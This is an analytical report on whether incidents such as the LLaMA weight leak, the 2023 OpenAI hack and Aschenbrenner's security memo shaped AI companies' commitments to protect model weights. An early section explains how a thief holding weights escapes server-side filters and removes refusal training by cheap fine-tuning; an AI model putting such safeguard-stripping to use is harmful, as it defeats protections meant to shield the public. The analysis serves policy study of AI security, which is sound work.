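# Breaches, Espionage Cases and Outside Warnings Before AI Companies Strengthened the Security of Their Model Weights

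## What was at risk, and what would show that an event led to stronger protection?

Model weights are the learned numbers that make an AI model work. Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind produce them by training a model on very large amounts of text and other data, and store them in files that can be terabytes in size. Anyone who copies the files can run and alter the model. In 2023 and 2024, the leading developers published their first commitments to protect weights from theft, and some later revised those commitments.

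Several events came before those documents or between them. The weights of Meta's language model LLaMA leaked onto the internet. A hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging. An engineer at Google copied confidential files about the company's AI chips. Security researchers, former OpenAI employees and a firm working for the US State Department warned that the laboratories were poorly protected. It is hard to establish whether the commitments were a response to these events, because companies seldom explain why they tighten their security, and because the documents came out so close together that most events were soon followed by one.

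### What a thief gains from the weights

The American research institute RAND (2024) focused its study of AI theft on the weights because they hold the result of everything expensive in training: computing power, data and improvements in method. Training GPT-4 took an estimated thousands of GPU-years (a GPU-year is one AI processor running for a year) and reportedly cost $78 million, while Google's Gemini Ultra reportedly cost nearly $200 million. A competitor would need all of those inputs again to reproduce such a model, but a thief with the weights would need only the architecture, which is the structure the weights fit into, and computing power to run the model. The thief may be able to infer the architecture from the files. RAND put the cost of running the model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), so the reported cost of training GPT-4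 would pay for more than 15 trillion tokens.

A thief can also escape most of a model's safeguards. Some of these run on the developer's servers, such as filters that check what users type and what the model answers, logs, and accounts that staff can close. They no longer apply when the thief runs the model on other machines. Other safeguards are in the weights themselves, because the model has been trained to refuse harmful requests, but a modest amount of further training removes them. Anthropic (2023), in version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, wrote that such safety training "can almost certainly be fine-tuned away" for less than 1% of what the model cost to train. The company therefore classifies a model by its underlying knowledge and abilities, whether or not safety training keeps it from using them. Google DeepMind's *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) gives the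 same reason for guarding weights: access to them "allows removal of most safeguards".

A developer also cannot recall a leaked model. By 2024, RAND counted at least one leading model, and perhaps a second, that had leaked permanently. It cited press coverage of LLaMA in March 2023 and of a model from the French company Mistral, whose chief executive confirmed a leak in January 2024. The size of the files helps the defender, since terabytes leaving a network are easier to notice than a short document. But customers expect to reach a commercial model online at any hour, so the developer cannot just keep the weights on a disconnected machine.

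Losing algorithmic secrets, the unpublished knowledge of how to build and train models, differs from losing model weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), compares the two. A thief can use stolen weights immediately, without further research. A stolen training method gives the thief nothing to run, but it can improve every model they train afterwards if they have the processors, data and engineers to use it. The report's example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. Someone who had stolen this technique before it was published could have made each new model they trained much more usable.

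Secret methods are also harder to guard than weights. A company can keep weights in a few places and monitor who accesses them, but methods are spread across code, documents, chat messages and people's memories. Participants in Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' workshop said that some of the most important secrets could leak through an overheard phone call. The two losses overlap somewhat, because weights can reveal some of the methods used to produce them.

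Chip designs are further from a working model, because someone who steals them still has to get the chips manufactured and then train a model on them. The theft of customer data harms the people and firms it describes and exposes the company to lawsuits, but it gives the thief no AI capability. An engineer who steals chip files shows his employer that its controls on staff are weak, and the employer may well infer that its weights need better controls too. But the theft does not show that anyone could have reached the weights, let alone that a foreign intelligence service could have.

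### How a safety framework works

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities require which safeguards, including security. Anthropic calls its framework a Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI a Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind a Frontier Safety Framework. METR, the non-profit that introduced the idea in 2023, counts twelve companies with such a policy in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Every policy except that of Naver, a Korean company, covers the security of model weights.

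In the security part, the developer names a capability in advance, tests its models for it, and promises a certain level of protection once a model has it. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), a model that reaches a Capability Threshold needs stronger protection, which the policy specifies as Required Safeguards. These safeguards are grouped into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with ASL-3 stricter than ASL-2.

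One of Anthropic's thresholds is whether a model could significantly help someone with, say, an undergraduate science degree to make and use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The company runs a full assessment when a model is notably more capable than the last one it assessed, which means either a fourfold increase in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) or six months of accumulated refinements. If staff cannot show that the model falls well short of the threshold, Anthropic acts as though the model had crossed it. The company must then move from the ASL-2 security standard, which should stop most opportunistic attackers, to ASL-3, which requires the weights to be highly protected against theft by attackers who do not work for a state.

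OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) rates models from "low" to "critical" in four areas of risk. If a model reaches "high" in any of them, or OpenAI forecasts that it will, the company commits to hardening its security against exfiltration, the unauthorised copying of protected data out of an organisation. This commitment depends on the model's rating before mitigations, which is sensible because a thief can remove them. *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024) presented the first version of Google DeepMind's framework, which calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. "Early warning" tests are meant to alert the company before a model reaches one, and a plan for security and deployment follows. The first version outlined tiers of security, and the second recommended a tier for each threshold, with especially high ones for models that could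 speed up or automate AI research.

The commitments that the US government negotiated in July 2023 are older and simpler, and contain no threshold. In the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), companies agreed to treat unreleased weights as core intellectual property. They would limit access to people whose jobs require it, keep the weights in a suitably secure environment and run a programme to detect insider threats (employees or contractors who use their legitimate access to steal or leak material). This undertaking applied only to models more powerful than the industry's frontier at the time, so it did not cover GPT-4, Claude 2 or any other model then on the market.

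In a safety framework, the measured ability of the model sets the level of security, regardless of whether there has been an incident. A developer whose models improve will reach its own thresholds and raise its protection even if nobody ever breaks in. Rising capability is therefore a rival explanation for almost every upgrade that followed a leak or a theft. The timing of an upgrade is also harder to interpret because, as OpenAI noted, hardening security needs lead time, and the work has to begin before the model that requires it exists.

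### When things happened, and who knew

A company can respond only to what it knows, and the public may find out much later or not at all. So each event has three dates: when it happened, when the developer learned of it, and when the public did. For two of the events, these dates are far apart. The New York Times reported the OpenAI breach more than a year after executives had told staff about it. The copying of Google's chip files had stopped months before the company found out, and the public learned of it when federal prosecutors unsealed an indictment.

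*One Way to Make AI More Secure* (2024), a RAND newsletter of 30 May, announced RAND's final report on model weights, but the companies had known of the project for some time. RAND released an interim version in 2023. Of the 32 experts RAND interviewed, 14 were senior staff at frontier AI companies, and Anthropic had already mentioned consultations with the authors in September 2023.

The date of the government's commitments comes from PBS's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023), which reports seven signatories.

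| Event or document | Happened | Developer knew | Public knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer copies Google's AI chip files | May 2022 to May 2023 | December 2023 to January 2024 | 6 March 2024 |
| Breach at OpenAI | Early 2023 | By April 2023 | 4 July 2024 |
| LLaMA weights leak | Early March 2023 | Within days | By 8 March 2023 |
| **White House commitments** | 21 July 2023 | Signatories, beforehand | 21 July 2023 |
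| **Anthropic's policy, version 1.0** | 19 September 2023 | – | 19 September 2023 |
| **OpenAI's Preparedness Framework** | 18 December 2023 | – | December 2023 |
| Report commissioned by the US State Department | Early 2024 | March 2024 at the latest | 11 March 2024 |
| **Google DeepMind's framework, first version** | 17 May 2024 | – | 17 May 2024 |
| RAND's final report on weights | May 2024 | In part from 2023 | 30 May 2024 |
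| Public warnings by former OpenAI employees | June 2024 | June 2024 at the latest | 4 June 2024 |
| **Anthropic's policy, second version** | 15 October 2024 | – | 15 October 2024 |
| **Google DeepMind's framework, second version** | 4 February 2025 | – | 4 February 2025 |

*Commitments and frameworks are in bold.*

The choice of date can reverse a conclusion about whether an event could have led to stronger protection. The breach at OpenAI became public half a year after the company's Preparedness Framework, but the company knew about it more than seven months before the framework, so the breach could have influenced it. At Google, an engineer began copying files more than a year before the White House commitments, but nobody at the company had noticed the theft by then, so it cannot have been Google's reason for signing them.

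The bold entries are the documents from the period in question. All three companies have since replaced their frameworks. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) replaced the 2023 text, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is version 3.1, and by December 2025 METR listed Google DeepMind's framework as version 3.0.

### Three grades of link

The connection between an event and a commitment can be of three strengths.

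- **Stated link:** the developer's own text, or a named official, says that the event or report shaped the commitment.
- **Matching link:** nobody says so, but the developer knew of the event first and the new measure addresses the failure that the event exposed.
- **Timing only:** the event came before the commitment and nothing else connects them.

A company's statement counts as a stated link only if it names what influenced the company. Anthropic stated a link to the White House commitments in September 2023, when it wrote that it would treat weights as core intellectual property "in keeping with our commitments earlier this year" and then repeated the White House's list of measures almost word for word. Google DeepMind wrote in 2025 that it had "drawn on wider research" to develop its security levels, but it named no research in that sentence, so the remark alone doesn't link the levels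 to a particular report. Anthropic's explanation that its October 2024 revision reflected "lessons we've learned over the last year" is also too general to count on its own.

Even a good stated link between an event and stronger protection needs some caution, because companies choose what to credit. A company can safely say that it listened to a government or consulted outside experts, but admitting that it tightened security because of a break-in is embarrassing and may be costly. Companies will therefore credit reports and official requests more often than breaches, even if breaches influenced their decisions just as much.

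A matching link depends on how specifically the new measure addresses the failure. Suppose a company discovers that an employee copied files to a personal account. If its next policy provides for monitoring such transfers, the measure fits the failure well. Encrypted storage of weights would fit poorly, because an employee with legitimate access can often open encrypted files too. Many published measures are so general that they fit nearly anything. Restricting access to those who need it and watching for disloyal insiders would fit almost any insider case, and companies were doing both for other trade secrets long before anyone worried about weights. The insider detection requested in the White House text is meant to be in line with the protection that companies give to their "most valuable intellectual property and trade secrets". A match is therefore stronger evidence when the measure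 is unusual than when any competent security team would have proposed it anyway.

A later document also has to be checked against the earlier one, because it can be more precise in one respect but commit the company to less in another. In 2023 Anthropic described ASL-3 security as making theft unlikely for non-state attackers and impossible for states "without significant expense". In its 2024 summary of the same standard, Anthropic mentioned only non-state attackers.

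### Paper, practice and silence

Committing to a security measure is different from putting it into operation, and either can happen first. Anthropic said in 2023 that it had started to implement its ASL-3 measures, but that full compartmentalisation of access to code (each employee sees only the code their job requires) "remains a goal". Dragan and colleagues wrote in May 2024 that Google DeepMind aimed to have its framework fully in place by early 2025, more than half a year after publication. OpenAI introduced its list of protective steps with the words "this might require", which leaves the company free to choose others.

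A company's security can also be stronger than its published policy. Google DeepMind says some aspects of its security may exceed the levels in its second framework. Those levels are recommendations for the whole field, and are weaker commitments than they appear. An incident might therefore have led a company to strengthen its security within a week but update its policy a year later, or never. Because public documents record only the policy changes, they may not show whether or when an incident led to stronger protection.

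Companies have reasons to keep incidents out of such documents. A description of how an attacker got in helps the next attacker, may interfere with a criminal investigation, and worries customers and investors. RAND, which generally favours more openness here, accepts that companies hold much security information that they "cannot effectively or responsibly communicate externally". Anthropic promises to publish key materials on the evaluation and deployment of its models, but with sensitive information removed.

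Some influences did not come through public documents. GovAI's *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, an analysis of the July 2023 commitments, cites the White House adviser Anne Neuberger as saying that the government had already briefed leading laboratories on cybersecurity. Such briefings could have influenced a company more than any newspaper story, but an outsider reading the frameworks would see no sign of them.

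A company's silence about an incident is therefore weak evidence that the incident did not influence its security policy. The strength of that evidence depends on how often companies would acknowledge an incident that had influenced them. If, for illustration, they would do so one time in ten, a reader who began by thinking influence as likely as not should lower the estimate from 50% to about 47% after finding no mention of the incident. If they would do so nine times in ten, the estimate should fall to about 9%. Companies' incentives suggest that the lower rate is closer to the truth for breaches. They have less reason to hide outside reports, so silence about those is somewhat stronger evidence against influence, but silence is not evidence of influence in either case.

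### Why timing proves little

Even with so much silence about causes, the fact that a commitment came within a few months of an event is little evidence that the event led to it, as a simple count shows. There are 672 days from 1 March 2023 to 31 December 2024. For each day, one can check whether any of the six documents in bold appeared on that day or in the 90 days after it.

The 90-day windows for the first three documents run together, covering all 241 days from 22 April to 18 December 2023. Google DeepMind's first framework adds the 91 days up to 17 May 2024, and Anthropic's second version adds the 91 days up to 15 October 2024. Google DeepMind's second version, published in February 2025, adds the 56 days from 6 November to the end of 2024. The total is 479 of 672 days, or 71%. Excluding the days of publication lowers it to 476, which is still 71%.

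An event on a random date in this period would thus have had about a 70% chance of seeming to lead to a new security document. Shortening the window lowers the chance to 49% at 60 days and 23% at 30 days. If the document must come from the company in question, with the White House commitments counted for each signatory, the chance of a coincidence within 90 days is 27% for OpenAI, 35% for Google and 36% for Anthropic. A close sequence at a single company is therefore worth a second look, but it does not establish that the event led to the document. The count also leaves out every other developer. METR records that sixteen companies agreed in May 2024 to publish safety frameworks, and each further document would raise the chance of a coincidence.

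Only two of the six real events were followed by one of these documents within 90 days of becoming public, a lower rate than for random dates. These were the Google indictment and the report for the State Department, and in both cases the document was Google DeepMind's first framework. The LLaMA leak falls outside the limit because the White House commitments came 135 days after the press coverage of 8 March 2023. The leak may still have influenced them, since companies and governments can easily take more than three months to negotiate a text. A short interval wouldn't prove a connection either, because short intervals are common even for random dates.

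## Did the LLaMA leak lead to stronger security commitments?

The leak of LLaMA in March 2023 was the first time a big technology company's proprietary AI model had leaked to the public, according to Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*. Meta then published the weights of its next model rather than guarding them more closely, and there is little sign that the leak influenced other developers' security commitments.

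### How the weights got out

Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023 as a family of four language models with between 7 and 65 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights). Meta's stated aim in *Introducing LLaMA* (2023) was to let researchers without much computing power study such models. People in academia, government, civil society and industrial laboratories could apply for access. Meta decided case by case and sent approved applicants a link to download the weights under a non-commercial licence.

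About a week later, a user called "llamanon" posted a torrent of the weights on 4chan, an anonymous message board. Torrent users download files from one another, so closing a single server doesn't stop the downloads. The Verge's *Meta’s powerful AI language model has leaked online* dates the post to 3 March, while Analytics India Magazine's *Meta’s LLaMA Leaked to the Public, Thanks To 4chan* dates it to the evening of 2 March, Indian time. Matthew Di Ferrante, a machine learning engineer, found that the leaked files matched the official ones when he compared them for The Verge.

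Someone then shared the torrent on the GitHub page where Meta had published LLaMA's code. They did so through a pull request, a code change that any user can propose, so the link did not come from Meta. In the title, the request's author urged the company to "save bandwidth by using a torrent", and they added the link to Meta's application form, apparently to mock the approval process.

The leaker was probably someone whom Meta had approved. The best evidence comes from Shawn Presser, an independent AI researcher who posted his full interview with The Verge under his GitHub name, shawwn. While downloading the torrent, he found that it contained the original link Meta had sent the leaker. The link still worked, so he downloaded LLaMA directly from Meta and told others how to do the same. Meta disabled the link within two hours. Presser then took about 90 minutes to copy the files to another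 host, where anyone could download them.

Presser did not think the leaker worked for Meta, and he expected that the company could identify them by checking the link against its list of recipients. Both conclusions depend on his guess about how the approval system worked. Analytics India Magazine reported that the files contained an identifier meant for tracing leakers. Meta refused to answer The Verge's questions about where the leak came from, and none of this coverage gives the leaker's real name.

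A Meta spokesperson told Vice that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process" and defended the release strategy. Meta also asked GitHub to remove a copy of the model for infringing its copyright. Fortune's *Meta's large language model leak awakens debate over open or closed* (2023) reported that week that Meta had no plans to give up open research.

### Why protection against theft would not have helped

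Most measures against theft keep unauthorised people from getting files, but Meta had sent these files to researchers itself. Encrypting its stored weights, monitoring its network for unusual transfers and restricting its own staff's access would not have stopped an approved researcher from uploading the files to 4chan. The case resembles an insider threat because the leaker probably had legitimate access and abused it, but a company's insider programme monitors employees and contractors and does not cover computers at outside universities.

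Meta could have prevented the leak by keeping the weights and letting researchers use the model through an API, which accepts inputs and returns the model's answers. However, researchers cannot retrain a model or examine its weights through an API, and Meta had released LLaMA partly to let them do so. Stricter vetting would have helped less, since the risk grows with every recipient. If each had a one in a thousand chance of leaking the files, the chance of a leak would be about 10% with 100 recipients and 63% with 1,000. Tracing codes may deter some people from leaking the files, but they cannot recover them after a leak.

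Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, thought Meta had ended up with the worst of both approaches. In CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*, he said LLaMA was still relatively closed to the general public but open to every malicious actor who looked for it.

### The senators' letter

On 6 June 2023, US senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. They led the Senate subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law. The Office of Senator Josh Hawley (2023) published their full letter in *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta, Warn of Misuse*.

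The senators alleged that Meta had released LLaMA with "seemingly minimal" protections and without any meaningful assessment of the risk. They argued that the company should have known the model would spread. They also complained that LLaMA would fulfil requests that ChatGPT refused, such as writing a message that asks for money while pretending to be from the recipient's son. This complaint was about the model's behaviour, and would have applied even if every approved researcher had kept the files private. The senators accepted that open models benefit research and competition, but thought that developers could update and control centralised models more effectively, at least for now.

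They asked nine questions and wanted answers by 15 June. Those that bear on security were:

- how many researchers Meta had approved, and how it had vetted them
- what technical and administrative safeguards it had used to keep the weights from the public
- what it had done since to track copies, including any takedown notices
- whether the leak had changed its policies on sharing models
- whether it had considered an API or a restricted environment instead
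- whether it had rules for when a model should not be available to the public

No written reply from Meta to the Senate letter appears to be public, and Blumenthal did not mention one when he recalled the letter at a Senate hearing on 25 July. Full answers would have settled much of what remains uncertain about the leak. Zuckerberg declined to comment to the technology news site VentureBeat, but told a staff meeting in the week of the letter that Meta remained committed to an "open science-based approach", according to the site's *Senate letter to Meta on LLaMA leak is a threat*.

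### How much harm the leak did

Several researchers and entrepreneurs thought the senators were worried about the wrong thing. Christopher Manning, director of the Stanford AI Lab, told VentureBeat that the release was not an unacceptable risk, because LLaMA was smaller and less capable than the largest models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. He added that an institute backed by the government of the United Arab Emirates had since published a better model, so withholding LLaMA would have made little difference. Vipul Ved Prakash said that spammers had much cheaper tools than language models. Prakash had an interest in the outcome, since his company, Together, was building open models on a recreation of LLaMA's training data. Manning's argument is sound for a model of LLaMA's strength in 2023, but it would not apply to a much stronger model with no published equivalent.

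The leak was useful to people outside the large companies. Within days, hobbyists had LLaMA running on a single consumer graphics card, and one researcher ran the smallest version on an ordinary processor. Presser found that much of the model's poor reputation came from the settings in Meta's code, and he got far better text after changing them. But Stella Biderman, director of the non-profit laboratory EleutherAI, told The Verge that the leak would probably damage trust between companies and academics and make companies less willing to share.

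There was little evidence of harm. The Verge quoted the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan that week, who had seen no documented cases of the predicted wave of malicious use of language models, though it was too early to judge LLaMA in particular. Three months later, the senators had two examples. People had used LLaMA to create profiles and automate conversations on the dating app Tinder, and Stanford had used it to build the chatbot Alpaca, which was soon taken offline for giving false information. But according to VentureBeat's *Meta reportedly making LLaMA commercially available despite lawmaker inquiries*, Meta had given Stanford the weights as an approved recipient, so Alpaca did not result from the leak.

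Even Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive and a critic of open release, told the Senate in July 2023 that the risks of the open models released so far were "relatively limited". Tech Policy Press' *Transcript* of the hearing shows that he was concerned about where things would be in two or three years. LLaMA itself gave a company that took this view little reason to tighten its security, although the leak did show how quickly a more dangerous model could spread.

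### What Meta did next

Meta continued to share its model weights after the leak. A week after the senators' letter, VentureBeat relayed a report that Meta was preparing a version of LLaMA for commercial use. In July 2023, Meta released Llama 2 with widely available weights. At the hearing, Blumenthal acknowledged that Meta had documented its safety work better for Llama 2 than for the first model, but he suspected that business decisions were driving its agenda.

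In the same month, Meta signed the White House commitments and promised to secure its unreleased weights. The promise covered only those weights, so Meta could keep it and still publish any model it chose. In March 2024, Meta argued in evidence to the US government that an open approach leads to "better, safer products, faster innovation, and a larger market" (Meta, 2024).

Meta published its first safety framework in February 2025, almost two years after the leak. The *Frontier AI Framework* (Meta, 2025) sorts models by how much they would help someone cause a catastrophe with cyberattacks or chemical or biological weapons, and bases both release decisions and security measures on the result.

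| Risk level | What the model would do | Release | Security of the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | Gives no significant help towards a catastrophe | Release | Depends on the release strategy |
| High | Helps significantly, but does not make a catastrophe possible | Do not release | Only a core research team has access, with protection against hacking and exfiltration |
| Critical | Makes possible an attack that nobody could otherwise carry out, and no safeguard fixes this | Stop development | Only a few experts have access, with protection as far as is "technically feasible and commercially practicable" |

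Under these rules, Meta could not share a high-risk model with outside researchers as it shared LLaMA. The measure therefore addresses the 2023 failure, which Meta knew about, so this is a matching link. The link is weak, because any developer that considered a model too dangerous to publish would also stop sending copies to universities. Meta itself connects the framework to the frontier AI safety commitments it signed in May 2024. LLaMA would presumably have counted as moderate risk anyway, and Meta now releases such models to everyone.

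The framework also gives Meta considerable discretion. *Meta Frontier AI Framework*, a commentary on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes it as mostly a promise not to release the weights of dangerous models. The commentary notes that Meta could avoid the requirement to stop development by defining a model's planned use narrowly enough.

Meta has since replaced this text with a second version, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, in which it favours open release less clearly. In 2025 it wrote that it intended "to continue to openly release models to the ecosystem". The corresponding passage of the new version omits that sentence, although the company still describes sharing weights as a benefit. Meta now lists closed and open release as two options for a new model. For either, it promises a public report that includes an overview of how it protects the weights against outside and internal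 threats. This is more than it offered in 2025, but no evidence links the change to the leak.

Publishing the weights removed the risk of theft for those models, since nobody needs to steal a file that Meta gives away. It did not address the senators' concern that Meta could not control what people did with LLaMA once they had it. Transformer's *Meta’s AI ‘safeguards’ are an elaborate fiction* makes the same point about the later Llama models. Publishing one model also does not protect the next one from theft while it is in development.

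It is hard to say whether the leak made Meta more open. Once LLaMA had spread widely, Meta had less to gain from restricting access to a similar model. But Meta had been publishing AI research and models for a decade, and according to the senators, its chief AI scientist had already called open models key to the company's commercial success. Meta might well have released Llama 2 openly even without the leak.

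### What other developers did

People at rival companies noticed the leak immediately. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, discussed LLaMA's release in his newsletter on 6 March 2023. CyberScoop quotes him as describing a "race to the bottom" from maximal control of models to maximal diffusion. So at least one of Anthropic's leaders knew about the leak and thought the wider trend was dangerous more than four months before the company described how it protected its own weights.

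Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security*, published on 25 July 2023, did not mention LLaMA. The main measure it recommended was two-party control, under which nobody has permanent access to critical systems, and an employee who needs access must give a colleague a reason and get approval for a limited time. It also recommended government standards for secure software development. These measures address hackers and disloyal employees, but they would not stop a researcher from leaking weights that a company had deliberately sent them.

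At the Senate hearing on the same day, Amodei treated theft and deliberate release as separate problems. He described the post as a response to the risk that a state, criminal or rogue organisation might steal a model that had cost millions of dollars to train. When Blumenthal later brought up LLaMA, Amodei talked about companies that release large models on purpose. Before the UK's AI safety summit that autumn, Anthropic's *Security controls including securing model weights* answered a question about weight security by referring readers to the July post.

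OpenAI came closer to addressing the failure at Meta. In an October 2023 statement quoted in VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*, it said that it did not distribute the weights of its proprietary and unreleased models outside OpenAI and its partner Microsoft, and that others could use its most capable models only through an API. Following this rule would prevent a leak like LLaMA's, unless the leak came from Microsoft. But OpenAI was describing an existing practice. When LLaMA leaked, Vice pointed out that OpenAI, Google and Microsoft were already keeping their newest models behind APIs and consumer products.

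For both companies, only timing links the leak to their security commitments. Their silence about LLaMA is stronger evidence against influence than silence about a breach of their own would be, because the leak embarrassed Meta and a rival that sold access to closed models could have cited it to its own advantage. Suppose there was a 50% chance that the leak influenced a rival, and a 50% chance that a rival it influenced would have mentioned it. The rival's silence then lowers the chance of influence to about one in three. The estimate shouldn't fall much further, because executives may prefer not to criticise another company in public. At the hearing, Amodei said he did not want to "call out" any company over its testing.

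Jason Clinton, Anthropic's head of information security, told VentureBeat that he spent almost half his time thinking about how to protect the file that held Claude's weights. But he agreed that the open models of the day "do not pose the biggest risks that we’re concerned about". He was preparing for criminals, terrorists and states that might steal much stronger models.

### The Mistral leak

The same kind of failure happened again ten months later, in January 2024, when a model called Miqu appeared on 4chan. Some testers found it as good as or better than Mistral's strongest open model. VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model* quotes a post in which Arthur Mensch, the company's chief executive, said that the model was Mistral's and that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer had leaked it.

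The leaked copy carried a watermark, a hidden mark of its origin, and was quantised, meaning that Mistral had stored the numbers less precisely to make the file smaller. The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* reports that Mistral had trained the model on top of Llama 2 for a few selected customers. Meta had given away the Llama 2 weights, but Mistral shared its model only with this small group and then lost control of it, much as Meta had lost control of LLaMA.

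Mensch played down the loss, calling the model an old one that Mistral had "distributed quite openly". It is unclear whether the company changed its arrangements with customers afterwards. It had less reason to do so than most companies, since it published other models itself, one of them by posting a torrent link. The LLaMA leak had evidently not persuaded every developer to stop giving weights to outsiders it could not supervise.

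## What did the 2023 breach at OpenAI and the memo about it change?

Meta and Mistral lost control of weights they had given to outsiders. In early 2023, a hacker broke into OpenAI and took details from staff discussions, but never reached the weights. Over the next year and a half, OpenAI published several security measures, most meant to protect weights. It did not mention the breach in any of them, and only one clause comes close to addressing what the hacker took.

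### What the hacker took

The New York Times reported the breach on 4 July 2024, in a story that also ran in The Star as *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too*. The hacker had entered OpenAI's internal messaging systems and copied details about the design of its technology from an online forum where employees discussed their latest work. The hacker did not get into the systems where OpenAI builds and houses its models. Executives told staff about the breach at a company meeting in San Francisco in April 2023. According to Silicon UK's summary of the Times story, *Hacker Stole OpenAI Internal Documents*, they also told the board. They did not tell the public, the FBI or any other law enforcement agency.

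OpenAI lost algorithmic secrets, but their value is hard to judge. The Times did not report which designs the employees had discussed, how long the hacker had access or how the hacker got in. The method of entry matters most for judging OpenAI's response, because a stolen password, a tricked employee and a flaw in the messaging software would each need a different remedy.

Most of these details come from two people who spoke to the Times anonymously. The newspaper was suing OpenAI for copyright infringement at the time, and disclosed this to its readers. The evidence that a breach took place is stronger, because an OpenAI spokeswoman, Liz Bourgeois, told the Times that the company had addressed the incident and informed the board.

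### Why OpenAI kept it private

According to the two sources, the executives did not tell the public because the hacker had stolen no information about customers or partners. The executives also believed that the hacker was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government, so they did not consider the breach a threat to national security.

The first reason may explain why OpenAI had no legal duty to announce the breach, since American breach-notification laws mostly concern personal data, but it has no bearing on how much the stolen designs were worth. The second reason is weaker. If a private individual could get into the messaging systems, a foreign intelligence service probably could have too. Some employees feared that China or another adversary could steal the company's technology in this way. Because OpenAI did not report the breach to the FBI, the bureau could not check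 the executives' belief about who the hacker was.

The executives may still have been right that this theft did little immediate harm. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, told the Times in June 2024 that even her company's latest technology would probably not be hugely harmful to society if someone else had it, though it might help a bad actor later. The hacker had only descriptions of technology from more than a year earlier. The breach was more worrying as evidence of weaknesses in OpenAI's security.

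### Aschenbrenner's memo and dismissal

Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's superalignment team, which was looking for ways to control AI systems much smarter than people. In a June 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he gave his account of what happened at the company.

Aschenbrenner said that in 2023 he wrote an internal memo about OpenAI's security, which he considered "egregiously insufficient" to stop foreign actors from stealing model weights or key algorithmic secrets. He shared it with a few colleagues and a couple of the company's leaders, who mostly told him it was helpful. After a "major security incident" a few weeks later, he sent the memo to a couple of board members. The board then apparently "hassled leadership about security". Within days he learned that leadership was very unhappy with him for going to the board, and human resources gave him an official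 warning. He said someone from human resources told him it was racist to worry about spying by the Chinese Communist Party.

OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner in April 2024. The Information, citing one person with knowledge of the situation, reported that the company had dismissed him and another researcher for allegedly leaking information, but it was unclear what they had leaked. Aschenbrenner told Patel that the supposed leak was a brainstorming document on preparedness, safety and security, which he had sent to three outside researchers for comment after removing a reference to a future computing cluster. He said that when he asked what was confidential in it, OpenAI pointed to a line about planning for artificial general intelligence (AI that matches or surpasses human intelligence) by 2027 or 2028. He did not think this was sensitive, because his team had publicly announced a four-year planning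 horizon.

He also said the company had told him explicitly that it would have warned him instead of firing him if he had not already received a warning over the memo. OpenAI disputes that it fired him over the memo. Bourgeois told the Times that the company appreciated the concerns he had raised, "and this did not lead to his separation".

The two accounts may conflict less than they seem to. OpenAI may have dismissed Aschenbrenner for sharing the document, but treated him less leniently because of the earlier warning. In that case, his decision to take his security concerns to the board would have contributed to the dismissal without being the official reason for it. The company's written warning and any dismissal letter would help settle this, but neither appears to be public.

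At first, only the fired employee's account was public. The blogger Zvi, in *OpenAI #8*, found it damning if true and complete, but warned that nobody outside knew what it left out. OpenAI had not responded after more than a week, and it did not reply to a request for comment for Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board*. Its denial appeared in the Times a month later.

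Both OpenAI and Aschenbrenner had reasons to tell the story in their own favour. The company was defending its reputation, while he was publishing a series of essays on AI and national security and launching an investment fund (Goldman, 2025, *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy*). One OpenAI researcher told Goldman that Aschenbrenner's readiness to annoy his superiors had been alarming. Aschenbrenner conceded to Patel that he had probably not been at his most diplomatic.

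### One incident or two?

The Times wrote that Aschenbrenner sent his memo to the board after the breach and that he had alluded to it on a podcast. The newspaper evidently took his "major security incident" to be the breach of early 2023. A day later, Morris (2024) went further in *Security issues plague OpenAI as scrutiny increases* and wrote that the breach "led" Aschenbrenner to send the memo.

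Like the Times, Aschenbrenner said that he went to the board after an incident. But he said he had written the memo a few weeks before the incident, while he was working at OpenAI, which is hard to reconcile with the date of the breach.

Aschenbrenner appears to have joined OpenAI after it had addressed the breach. Patel described him as part of the initial superalignment team, which OpenAI announced in July 2023. Aschenbrenner also said that the company fired him just before his "cliff", the date on which an employee first becomes entitled to shares. The cliff usually comes after one year, so if he had not quite reached it in April 2024, he probably started no earlier than April 2023. In the fuller version of her statement, which both Silicon UK and Cyber Daily quote, Bourgeois said that OpenAI had addressed the incident and shared it with the board "before he joined the company".

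If these dates are right, Aschenbrenner could not have written an internal memo a few weeks before the breach. Either the Times treated two incidents as one, or at least one of the accounts is wrong.

Two separate incidents seem more likely than one. The directors already knew about the breach of early 2023, so it would have been a strange reason to send them an urgent memo months later. According to a footnote in Patel's transcript, a link that once accompanied the words about the incident did not point to the one Aschenbrenner meant. But the footnote identifies neither the linked item nor the incident he meant, so he may still have meant the breach reported in the Times.

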